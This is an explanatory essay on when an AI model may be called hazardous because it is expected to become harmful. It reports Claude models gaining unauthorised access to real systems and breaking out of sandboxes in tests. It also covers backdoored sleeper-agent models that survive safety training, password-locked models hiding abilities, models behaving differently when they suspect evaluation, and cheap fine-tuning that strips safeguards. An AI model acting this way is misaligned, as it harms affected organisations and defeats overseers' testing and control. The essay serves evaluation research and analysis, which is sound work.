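# Classifying an AI system as already hazardous because it is predicted to become harmful

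## What it means to call an AI system hazardous

Developers, regulators and critics call AI systems hazardous for different reasons. Some mean that a system has already hurt someone. Others mean that it could do so today, that nobody can rule that out, or that it will become dangerous once its developer trains it further. Each claim needs its own evidence. The last is unusual because anyone who makes it is classifying a system as hazardous now for a property that, by their own account, it may not yet have.

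Suppose a company is halfway through training an AI model. Its engineers save a copy, and it passes every safety test they have. But the engineers have watched earlier models improve during training, and they expect the finished one to be able to break into well-defended computer systems. What can they truthfully say about the saved copy?

### Models, tests and thresholds

A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as text, code or commands to other software. An AI system is a larger product that combines one or more models with an interface, tools and filters. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal parts affect one another.

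During training, software sets those numbers, the weights, by repeatedly adjusting them against examples or rewards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the process into pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and post-training, which refines its abilities and behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. The half-trained copy and the version that a company finally releases are both checkpoints. Engineers can load a checkpoint, test it, and resume training from it.

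An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might put a model on a simulated network and score whether it retrieves a protected file. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). A failed test is direct evidence only about performance. Testers try to close the gap through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do.

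A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which an AI system requires stronger safeguards. An example might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Developers set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, covers the policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them.

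### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers had settled definitions of harm, hazard and risk before anyone applied these words to advanced AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on who is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm.

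The same hazard can therefore carry very different risks. OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion poses a greater risk if many people live nearby. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. The underlying capabilities are identical, and the risk depends on who gets which form.

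According to ISO/IEC, all products and systems contain hazards, so calling one "hazardous" conveys little unless the speaker names the harm and says how likely it is. Writers on AI often do neither. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the AI literature often uses "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably. Specialists also disagree about what counts as a hazard. Most include goal misspecification, in which a developer trains a model towards an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) asks whether goal misspecification is a hazard on its own, or only in a system that is also superintelligent and deliberately scheming.

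The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, offered definitions specific to AI in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four groups of harm count:

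- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to communities, to property or to the environment.

An "AI hazard" is the same sort of occurrence or circumstance at an earlier stage, when it "could plausibly lead to" an incident. This definition includes near misses. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out the OECD's later reporting scheme, keeps both definitions.

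An OECD hazard is thus an event or a state of affairs rather than a property of a model. The 2024 paper broadens this slightly by clarifying that hazards also include models and elements of a system's design, training and operating context, and can be present at any stage of the system's life. By contrast, OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, keeps the wording "a potential source of harm" and applies it to products and substances themselves.

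The two usages can classify the half-trained model differently. On the product-safety reading, the saved copy is hazardous if it is itself a potential source of harm. The OECD wording also covers development, so if continuing this training run could plausibly lead to an incident, the project may already be an AI hazard, even if the saved copy can do nothing dangerous. It is reasonable to report this about the project, but shortening it to "the model is hazardous" applies the training run's label to the saved copy.

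All these definitions concern possible future harm. A hazard need not have hurt anybody, so it would be a mistake to reject a claim of hazard merely because it mentions the future. But a person who calls petrol a hazard is predicting what petrol, as it is, would do near a flame. The engineers are predicting that their model, which is not yet a hazard, will become one when further training gives it an ability it lacks.

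### Four claims and the evidence for each

A speaker who calls an AI model hazardous may be making any of these claims:

- **(a)** It has done harm.
- **(b)** It could or would do harm now, under conditions that can arise.
- **(c)** The evidence cannot exclude (b).
- **(d)** It will come to satisfy (b) after further change.

A present-tense finding is a judgment that (b) holds, based on evidence about the model as it is now. Treating the model as dangerous because of (c) is a precautionary designation, and treating it as dangerous because of (d) is predictive classification.

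**Past harm.** Establishing claim (a) requires a documented harm and evidence that the model caused it. Refuting it requires searching everything the model has done, and searches miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Staff later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, among transcripts the scan had overlooked. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

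All four incidents happened during evaluations. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. So the half-trained copy having only run in tests is decent evidence against (a), but not proof. The claim must also name the harm. Perset and Aranda point out that training on proprietary information could infringe copyright before anyone deploys the system. That kind of harm would not be evidence about whether the system breaks into computers.

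**Present danger.** One sound demonstration is enough to show that a model *could* do harm. If the half-trained copy breaks into a realistic, well-defended network once, a hundred earlier failures do not matter. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model could not do harm, since better prompts or tools might have succeeded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes more generally that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

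Passed tests alone therefore don't refute (b). The testers must have tried about as hard as a capable attacker would, with safeguards off if a thief could remove them. Ideally, they should also be able to show that the model fails at some step that every break-in requires. The half-trained copy's clean results count against (b) to the degree that the testers did this. The boundary between (b) and (d) isn't sharp, because elicitation may itself include some extra training. A little fine-tuning that uncovers an ability bears on (b), whereas months of training that create one belong under (d).

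Claim (c), that danger has not been excluded, is about what the testers know. It could be true of a model at a laboratory that tested it badly and false of an identical copy at a laboratory that tested it well. A critic establishes the claim by showing that the tasks were too easy, that the score came close to the threshold, or that the model behaved differently when it appeared to detect a test. Better testing resolves the doubt, either by excluding the danger or by finding that the model is dangerous now.

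A model can meet (c) too easily. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) held that tests in general were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Read strictly, that makes (c) true of a great many models, so anyone who acts on (c) needs to state how much assurance would be enough. Developers do act on it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with added safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The half-trained copy's passing every test does not settle whether (c) is true of it. That also depends on how hard the tests were and whether anyone tried to draw hacking ability out of the model.

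**Expected danger.** Nobody can observe whether (d) is true until the change has happened. Before then, engineers can offer indirect evidence, such as rising scores from one checkpoint to the next or the record of earlier models trained the same way. The forecast is refuted if they finish the model, test it thoroughly and find that it lacks the ability. Cancelling the project also refutes the forecast, though this is less informative. The claim depends on an unstated condition, that somebody will make the change, and in the example the developer making the forecast also decides whether to do so.

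The "it" that is predicted to become harmful can also be ambiguous. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, recognises that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and that which of them "model" means depends on context. People ordinarily speak of the half-trained model and the finished model as the same model at different stages, but they are separate files. The saved checkpoint will not change, and the engineers' fear is about a later set of weights trained from it.

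They can therefore be almost certain of (d) and deny (a) and (b) without contradiction. Today they can truthfully say that this checkpoint has not shown the ability, that their tests rule it out to a stated degree, and that they expect its successor to have it. This does not entitle them to say that they have a model that can break into well-defended systems.

### Capability and propensity

The phrase "could or would" in claim (b) covers both capabilities, which are what a model can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the distinction in nearly the same words. The European Commission's chapter lists the two separately as sources of risk, with offensive cyber skills among the capabilities and disregard for legal duties among the propensities. A further list covers "affordances" and context,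 such as the tools a model can use and how closely people oversee it.

The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in educational testing, which gives the probability of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply success rises around that difficulty. More ability never lowers P. For a propensity, they replace the single difficulty with a band that has a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

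P ∝ σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and P decreases on either side of the band. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless model that picks the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one that picks the certain $10 both choose badly, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

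The team pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of several such tendencies. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks the team had held back, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either alone. The tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The result supports measuring capabilities and propensities separately, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a tendency to deceive or attack.

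A dangerous propensity usually shows up as a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, though the same model was used in all of them. The rate also reflects the test conditions, since the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and were running the model without its usual cyber safeguards.

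Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions from one version to the next. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic still found that 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests, and an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said 5.2 roughly doubled 5.1's results in finding software flaws.

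In these models, misbehaviour did not grow with skill, so predicting one from the other would have been a mistake. The engineers in the example have forecast a capability, which is enough to raise a concern about misuse, where a person directs the model's skill toward harm. If they also fear that the finished model will break into systems unasked, they need a separate forecast of its propensity to do so, based on separate evidence. Evidence about propensity is harder to trust. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the drop from 39% to 3.1% may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

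## Dangers a model already has but has not shown

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Saying it would break if dropped describes the glass as it is today. Many warnings about AI models also describe the present in this way. If a model would write working malware for anyone who phrased the request cleverly, it is dangerous now, even if nobody has found the phrasing yet. Such a warning belongs under claim (b), that the model could or would do harm now, even though it sounds like the forecast in claim (d).

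### Fragility, finks and masks

Philosophers call fragility a disposition, meaning a property that a thing has because of what it would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest account, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine endorsed. On this "simple conditional analysis", an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. So a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck.

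If that analysis were right, testers could settle any question about a disposition by applying the stimulus and watching. In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample in which the test itself changes the disposition. He imagined a dead electrical wire and a device, the "electro-fink", that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so it counts as live under the analysis, even though it is dead. If the device works in reverse, it cuts the power to a live wire at the moment of contact, so the live wire counts as dead.

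Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that the reversed device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. He adds the case of a sorcerer who grows fond of a fragile glass and resolves to cast a spell making it sturdy the instant anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck. But it matches every other glass from its production line in all internal respects, and Lewis holds that exact internal duplicates, under the same laws of nature, share their dispositions. The glass is therefore still fragile, and its protection comes entirely from the sorcerer. A company that monitors how customers use its model, ready to cut off access at the first sign of misuse, is in much the same position. Its monitoring may prevent the harm without making the model any less capable of causing it.

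Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different failure, in which the disposition stays but something blocks its effect. Philosophers call the blocker a mask. For example, packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it sturdier. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) retells Bird's example of a person who swallows poison and then takes an antidote. The poison was disposed to kill, but the antidote stopped it from doing further damage.

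Lewis repairs the analysis by saying that a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the stimulus came and the thing kept the property long enough. This handles the sorcerer's glass, which would break if struck while it stayed as it is. It does not obviously handle masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still survives the blow. Choi and Gundersen defend the original analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is disposed to break when struck *without its packing*. Testers of AI models don't need to settle this dispute, because on either view they must state the circumstances they mean and check whether anything in the test interfered.

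### What a failed test shows

Philosophers have also adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning. Under one version, the Conditional Analysis of Model Abilities, a model can do a task if there are background conditions, such as a way of prompting it, under which its output reliably succeeds whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. Proponents use "trying" as shorthand for being directed at the task, without implying that the model has a will.

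Testers can check whether a model's output is an attempt at a task by varying the input. Suppose they ask the half-trained model from the earlier example to fetch a protected file from a server. They then move the file to another server, and separately reword the request. If the model's commands change with the server but not with the wording, its output counts as an attempt. Printing the same apology every time does not count as an attempt.

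When a model refuses a task in a test, that is not evidence that it can't do it, so testers should set refusals aside and look only at attempts. A failed attempt is evidence only that the model lacks the ability under the conditions tested, and testers can't try every condition. Successes can mislead too, because a model that has memorised the solution to a hacking puzzle may solve it without being able to hack. Testers can detect this by altering the puzzle.

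The analysis also explains what safety training usually does. Developers commonly train a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it attempt harmful tasks far less often but mostly doesn't change how often it succeeds when it does attempt them. A filter that blocks harmful outputs is what philosophers call a mask, and the model behind it keeps the ability. The analysis has trouble with a hypothetical model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it attempt a harmful task. It might still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to say that it has the ability.

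### Must the weights change?

These ideas suggest that a danger is present if the harm is possible without any change to the model's weights. If someone would have to change the weights first, the danger is only expected, and the claim is about a different set of weights that may never exist.

The weights play the role of Lewis's internal property, and the prompt plays the role of the blow that breaks the glass. Two identical copies of a model would respond alike to the same prompt, given the same tools and settings, apart from any randomness in how the software picks words. So if one copy writes malware when a user types a certain sentence, the other is equally dangerous, even on a computer where nobody will ever type that sentence.

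The test also guards against the opposite mistake, which is to treat a danger the testers created as one the model already had. If testers retrain a model for weeks and it then breaks into a network, the retraining may have made it dangerous, just as the electro-fink makes the dead wire live. The testers have shown that the retrained model is dangerous, but the original need not be.

### Hidden triggers and hidden abilities

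The clearest case of a danger that ordinary testing would miss is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes how Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such models in their 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods: further training on examples of good behaviour, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. None of these removed the backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better.

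A likely reason is that training changes weights only where there is something to correct. If the trigger never appears during safety training, the model's answers already look good, so the training does little to weaken the part of the network that produces the bad ones.

This model is already dangerous, even if someone describes it as one that will turn harmful in 2024. The weights that would make it insert the flaws are in place, and a user could trigger that behavior early by typing 2024 in a prompt. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would not discover the danger.

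Hubinger's team deliberately planted a hidden behaviour in a model and showed that it can survive safety training. Their experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception that arises by accident. The result doesn't establish that bound, because an accidental tendency might be easier or harder to train away than a planted one.

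According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) later found that linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity, could tell whether the backdoor was active. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that, given one random case with the backdoor active and one without, a probe would give the active case the higher score more than 99 times in 100. So a danger that does not show in a model's ordinary answers may still be detectable in its internal activity. However, the researchers knew there was a backdoor to find, and someone inspecting an ordinary model would not know whether there was anything to find.

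*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers hid an ability, rather than a bad behaviour as Hubinger's team did, to find out whether testers could recover it. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password.

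They tested this on code generation, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions, with between 3,726 and 15,439 problems in each set:

- Where the model had to write long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.
- Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject outside the lock did little.
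- Examples from a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability.
- With no examples, only a signal marking answers right or wrong, the researchers still recovered most of the coding ability. This worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so poor that it rarely produced a correct one to reward.

Comparing the two sets of experiments helps explain when a hidden property shows up. A password-locked model performs badly when tested, so a good example contradicts its behavior and gives training something to correct. Training has nothing to correct in a model with a backdoor, because that model behaves well when tested.

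The password experiments also show the size of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do. A tester who never tried extra training would have judged the 7-billion-parameter model to be only as skilled as one a seventh of its size. But this training worked best with excellent examples, which testers may not have if a model's hidden ability exceeds their own. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that an ability specifically strengthened and then locked by training may be easier to recover than one hidden for another reason. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data.

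Their definitions fit the changed-weights test. A model "possesses" an ability, even one it has not shown, if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself, so it may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French dictionary. Abilities that appear only after retraining do not count, though the researchers note that anyone who can retrain the model could still exploit them.

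### A model that behaves well while watched, or while weak

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise. Its weights are the same in both situations, so the danger is present even during the test. Observation masks the danger, but the mask is unusual because the mechanism that suppresses the bad behaviour is inside the model.

Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can keep it from showing a disposition it has. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* (2008) argues that nothing inside an object can serve as a fink or an antidote to the object's own dispositions. If so, a model whose weights always suppressed an attack would not be disposed to attack. Other philosophers reject the argument, but the dispute does not affect the case of a model that holds back only when observed. Such a model is disposed to attack when unobserved, and that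 is the disposition that matters once it is in use.

A model that behaves well only while it is weak is harder to classify, because it could gain strength in different ways. An operator might give it an administrator's password or run a thousand copies of it at once. If it would then seize control of the company's servers, it is already dangerous, because its weights have not changed. But if it would gain its strength from another six months of training, its weights would change, and its tendencies could change along with its skills. Calling the current model dangerous is then a forecast, which requires evidence that the harmful tendency will survive the training. The omnipotence test, which classifies a system by what it would do with unlimited power, does not by itself distinguish between these two ways of gaining strength.

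### A model that needs a new tool

Tools and better prompts can greatly improve a model that already exists. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such gains on a single scale by estimating how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and an unaided model would need C′ to reach that score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score as much as using five times the computing power in training would have.

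They ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results, so many of the figures are lower bounds and each is rough. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Sorting a few of them by the changed-weights test gives this:

| Enhancement | Do the weights change? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
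|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | No | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Training to use a web browser | Yes | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | 1 |
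| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Yes | Over 20 on several benchmarks | About 0.1% | 1 |

The enhancements that leave the weights unchanged are more troubling for a tester, because anyone with access to the model might add them the day after the test, and the model would have been dangerous all along. This holds only if the tool exists or somebody could readily build it. A model that could do harm only with a machine nobody has invented would count as presently dangerous under the changed-weights test. But it would not meet the condition in claim (b), that the circumstances can arise, so a warning about it would be a forecast about future machines.

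A change in surroundings can also remove a danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a key that loses its power to open a particular front door when the owner replaces the lock, although the key itself has not changed. Similarly, a model that can break into a company's network may lose that power when the company repairs its software.

The 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much an outsider could add to a newly released model, because developers have since built in many of these enhancements. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss, released in 2025, to use a browser and to reason at length. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried several more ways to improve its hacking, including having it imitate a stronger model's successes and choose among several candidate steps. None added more than four percentage points.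 This result covers only one model in one field, and the researchers acknowledge that their supporting software was basic.

### A model that strangers can retrain

The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Some harms would become possible only after the weights were changed, but anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

Retraining a model can cost very little if the aim is only to remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an earlier finding that fine-tuning on ten carefully designed examples, for less than $0.20, could undo a model's safety training. This worked on the open-weight Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without releasing its weights. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough if the developer sells retraining as a service. This kind of retraining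 changes whether a model attempts a harmful task and need not teach it anything new, so it is better seen as revealing a danger the model already had.

Adding an ability takes more work. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as its staff could make it in biology and hacking. The staff were simulating an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then compared the results with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

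Wallace and colleagues report that retraining made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outscored human experts. Part of the gain came from ending the refusals and part from better knowledge and browsing. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a model OpenAI had judged to be below High, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.

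Retraining did little to improve the model's hacking. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The original model had not refused these tasks, so refusals were not hiding an ability that retraining could reveal. This result is much better evidence of a missing ability than an ordinary failed test, because the testers had worked hard to create the ability.

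OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The study is limited because the company was testing its own product before its own release decision, the training data was fairly small, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The argument also relies on the earlier judgement that o3 was below High. Even so, the staff were right to test a retrained version, because they could not recall the model once it was public.

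### How much modification should count?

The changed-weights test is weakest for open-weight models. Applied strictly, it would class a danger that someone can release for twenty cents as only a forecast about somebody else's model. But if every possible modification counted, almost every model would be hazardous, because a developer with enough money and data could turn nearly any set of weights into a dangerous one. At the extreme, the developer would replace every number in the file, and none of the danger would come from the original.

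One way to judge whether a model is already hazardous is to compare the cost of making it dangerous with the cost of training a new model from scratch. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and found that retraining for an enhancement typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model of that size, those shares are $500,000 and $5,000. If a few thousand dollars can make a model dangerous, nearly all the expensive work has already been done, and it is fair to call the model hazardous as it stands. But if making a half-trained model dangerous would take the remaining half of an expensive training run, a thief who stole it would still have most of the hard work to do.

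Stripping an open-weight model of its safeguards takes skill and motivation as well as money. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Skill is less of an obstacle because one expert can publish a modified model for everyone else to download. People have already posted "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

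It is less clear whether the hazard should depend on how likely someone is to make the change. In safety engineering, that likelihood is part of the risk rather than the hazard. Some philosophers, however, build likelihood into the disposition itself. Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it, which also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. On this account, how hazardous a model is would depend on how many plausible users, with plausible budgets, could do harm with it. But it is hard to decide which cases to include and how much weight to give each. The same difficulty arises for anyone following OpenAI's model card, which calls for testing a "reasonable range" of feasible modifications, and for lawyers applying the phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit".

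No formula determines that range, so a claim that a model is hazardous because people could modify it should name the modification, its cost and the skill required. OpenAI's study nearly does this, since its conclusion is about an attacker with a stated budget and level of expertise. Such a conclusion can become outdated. The published weights of gpt-oss will not change, but better training data and cheaper computing could allow attackers to make a dangerous version that they could not have made in 2025.

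## The argument from a model's expected development

If a danger will appear only after someone changes a model's weights, a warning about it is a forecast. Some people would class the model as dangerous today anyway, because they trust the forecast. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion, with D standing for a dangerous property such as the ability to break into well-defended networks:

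1. Models on this trajectory very probably acquire D.
2. This model is on the trajectory.
3. What will very probably acquire D may be classed as having D now.
4. Therefore, this model may be classed as having D now.

A trajectory is how a property develops over training, or from one model version to the next. In the earlier example, previous models learned to hack by the end of training, and the company is training the half-finished model the same way, so the engineers would already classify it as dangerous. The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 1 and 2 are factual and by themselves yield only a prediction, which premise 3, a rule about classifying, turns into a judgment about the present.

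### A potential president

Philosophers have argued over a rule like premise 3 for decades, mostly in the debate about abortion, where some hold that a fetus has a person's right to life because it will become a person. Stanley Benn and Joel Feinberg answered that a potential president of the United States does not yet command its army. Eberl, in *Defending the Argument from Potential*, gives the standard modern version: Barack Obama, as a boy in Hawaii, had no right to order American troops into Afghanistan. (Eberl's own view is that a fetus is already a person, so that it doesn't need the rule.)

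*Revisiting the argument from fetal potential* (Manninen, 2007) collects similar replies. Peter Singer observed that Prince Charles did not yet have the rights of a king, and that dropping a live chicken into boiling water is much worse than doing the same to an egg. David Boonin called it a logical error to infer that something has a property from its potential to have it.

Greater confidence in the forecast does not help the argument. Better evidence could remove the doubt expressed by "very probably" in premise 3, but even certainty about the future would not change what is true today, just as Charles was not king during his seventy years as heir to the throne.

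Manninen accepts these examples but thinks they prove less than Singer and Boonin suppose. In each one, a person must actually have the status to have the right, as only a king has the rights of a king. Where a right doesn't require actually having the status, potential can count. Her example is that healthy people, not only sick ones, have a claim to health insurance because they could fall ill.

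Her reply shows that "may be classed as" is ambiguous. The sentence "this model can break into well-defended networks" is true only if the model can do so now, whatever it is predicted to do later. The sentence "this model belongs under our strictest security rules" is different, because a company can apply those rules to any model it likes, including one that cannot yet hack. Premise 3 is plausible on the second reading, but people who restate the conclusion as "the model is dangerous" have switched to the first.

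The premise also needs some limit on what counts as being about to acquire a property. Feinberg pointed out in an appendix on "the paradoxes of potentiality" that dehydrated orange powder is potentially orange juice, but also potentially a poison (add water and arsenic) and a building block (add cement). With enough additions, anything is potentially anything. He suggested three questions to narrow the idea. The first is whether the thing itself matters more to the result than the additions do. A pauper is not a good example of a "potential millionaire", because the change would come entirely from the added million dollars. The second is how easily somebody could obtain and combine the additions, and the third is whether the change would happen in the normal course of events if nobody prevented it.

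The half-trained model fits some of these criteria well and others badly. As long as the company intends to finish the run, completion is the normal course of events, just as powder normally becomes juice because its makers and buyers intend it to. But the remaining training is an expensive addition, and the hacking ability would come largely from it. For a thief without a data centre, finishing the model would be neither easy nor normal. Feinberg conceded that his criteria depend on human purposes and techniques. The same file could therefore have far more potential in the company's hands than in the thief's, which makes potential an awkward basis for a label that is supposed to describe the file.

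### Whether it is the same model

Premise 2 assumes that the system that passes the tests today is the same system that will be dangerous later. In *Potentiality switches and epistemic uncertainty*, Pereira Daoud, Dondorp and colleagues (2023) describe Stephen Buckle's distinction between the potential to *become* something and the potential to *produce* it. Defenders of the argument from potential say that an embryo becomes an adult because it drives its own development and remains the same organism throughout. They say that a sperm and an egg only produce an adult, since neither is the same individual as the resulting adult.

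In *Why Potentiality Matters*, Stone (1987) defines a fetus as a potential adult if its normal growth would lead to an adult animal that is the same individual as the fetus. He adds that a creature's genetic constitution mainly determines this growth. The more that other factors determine it, the less assurance there is that the resulting creature is the same individual as the original one.

By this standard, the case for regarding a checkpoint as the future dangerous model is weak, because the developer's choice of examples and rewards shapes much of what further training produces.

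Copying makes the difficulty worse. Suppose the company duplicates the half-trained model, then trains one copy on network security and the other on medical records. The first learns to hack and the second does not. Both descend from the checkpoint in the same way, but they differ from each other, so the checkpoint cannot be identical with both. Stone argues similarly that a cell that divides into duplicates does not survive, because one thing cannot be two. The checkpoint was at the start of two trajectories, only one of them towards D, and which one a copy followed would depend on a decision the company had not yet made.

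A successor model is even further removed from the current one, and if the company trains it from fresh weights, it isn't built from the current model at all. In that case, the company's *series* of models is on the trajectory, not the current model. Premise 1 is most naturally read as being about such a series and premise 2 as being about a single file, but the change is easy to miss because "model" can mean either.

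A defender can reply that a regulator could follow ordinary speech and stipulate that all the checkpoints of one training run count as one model. This convention is reasonable and makes premise 2 true for a single run, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. The same model can be hazardous at a later checkpoint without being hazardous at an earlier one, just as Charles was the same man as prince and as king but was not yet king while he was prince.

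### Forecasts that people act on

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how well anyone can predict dangerous properties. Even with unlimited data, a forecast can turn out false because the people who hear it change the outcome. A developer who expects a model to learn hacking can stop the training run or remove the relevant material from the training data. If that works, the forecast as stated was false, even though the developer was right to act on it. Afterwards, a successful warning looks the same as a false alarm, because in both cases there is no dangerous model.

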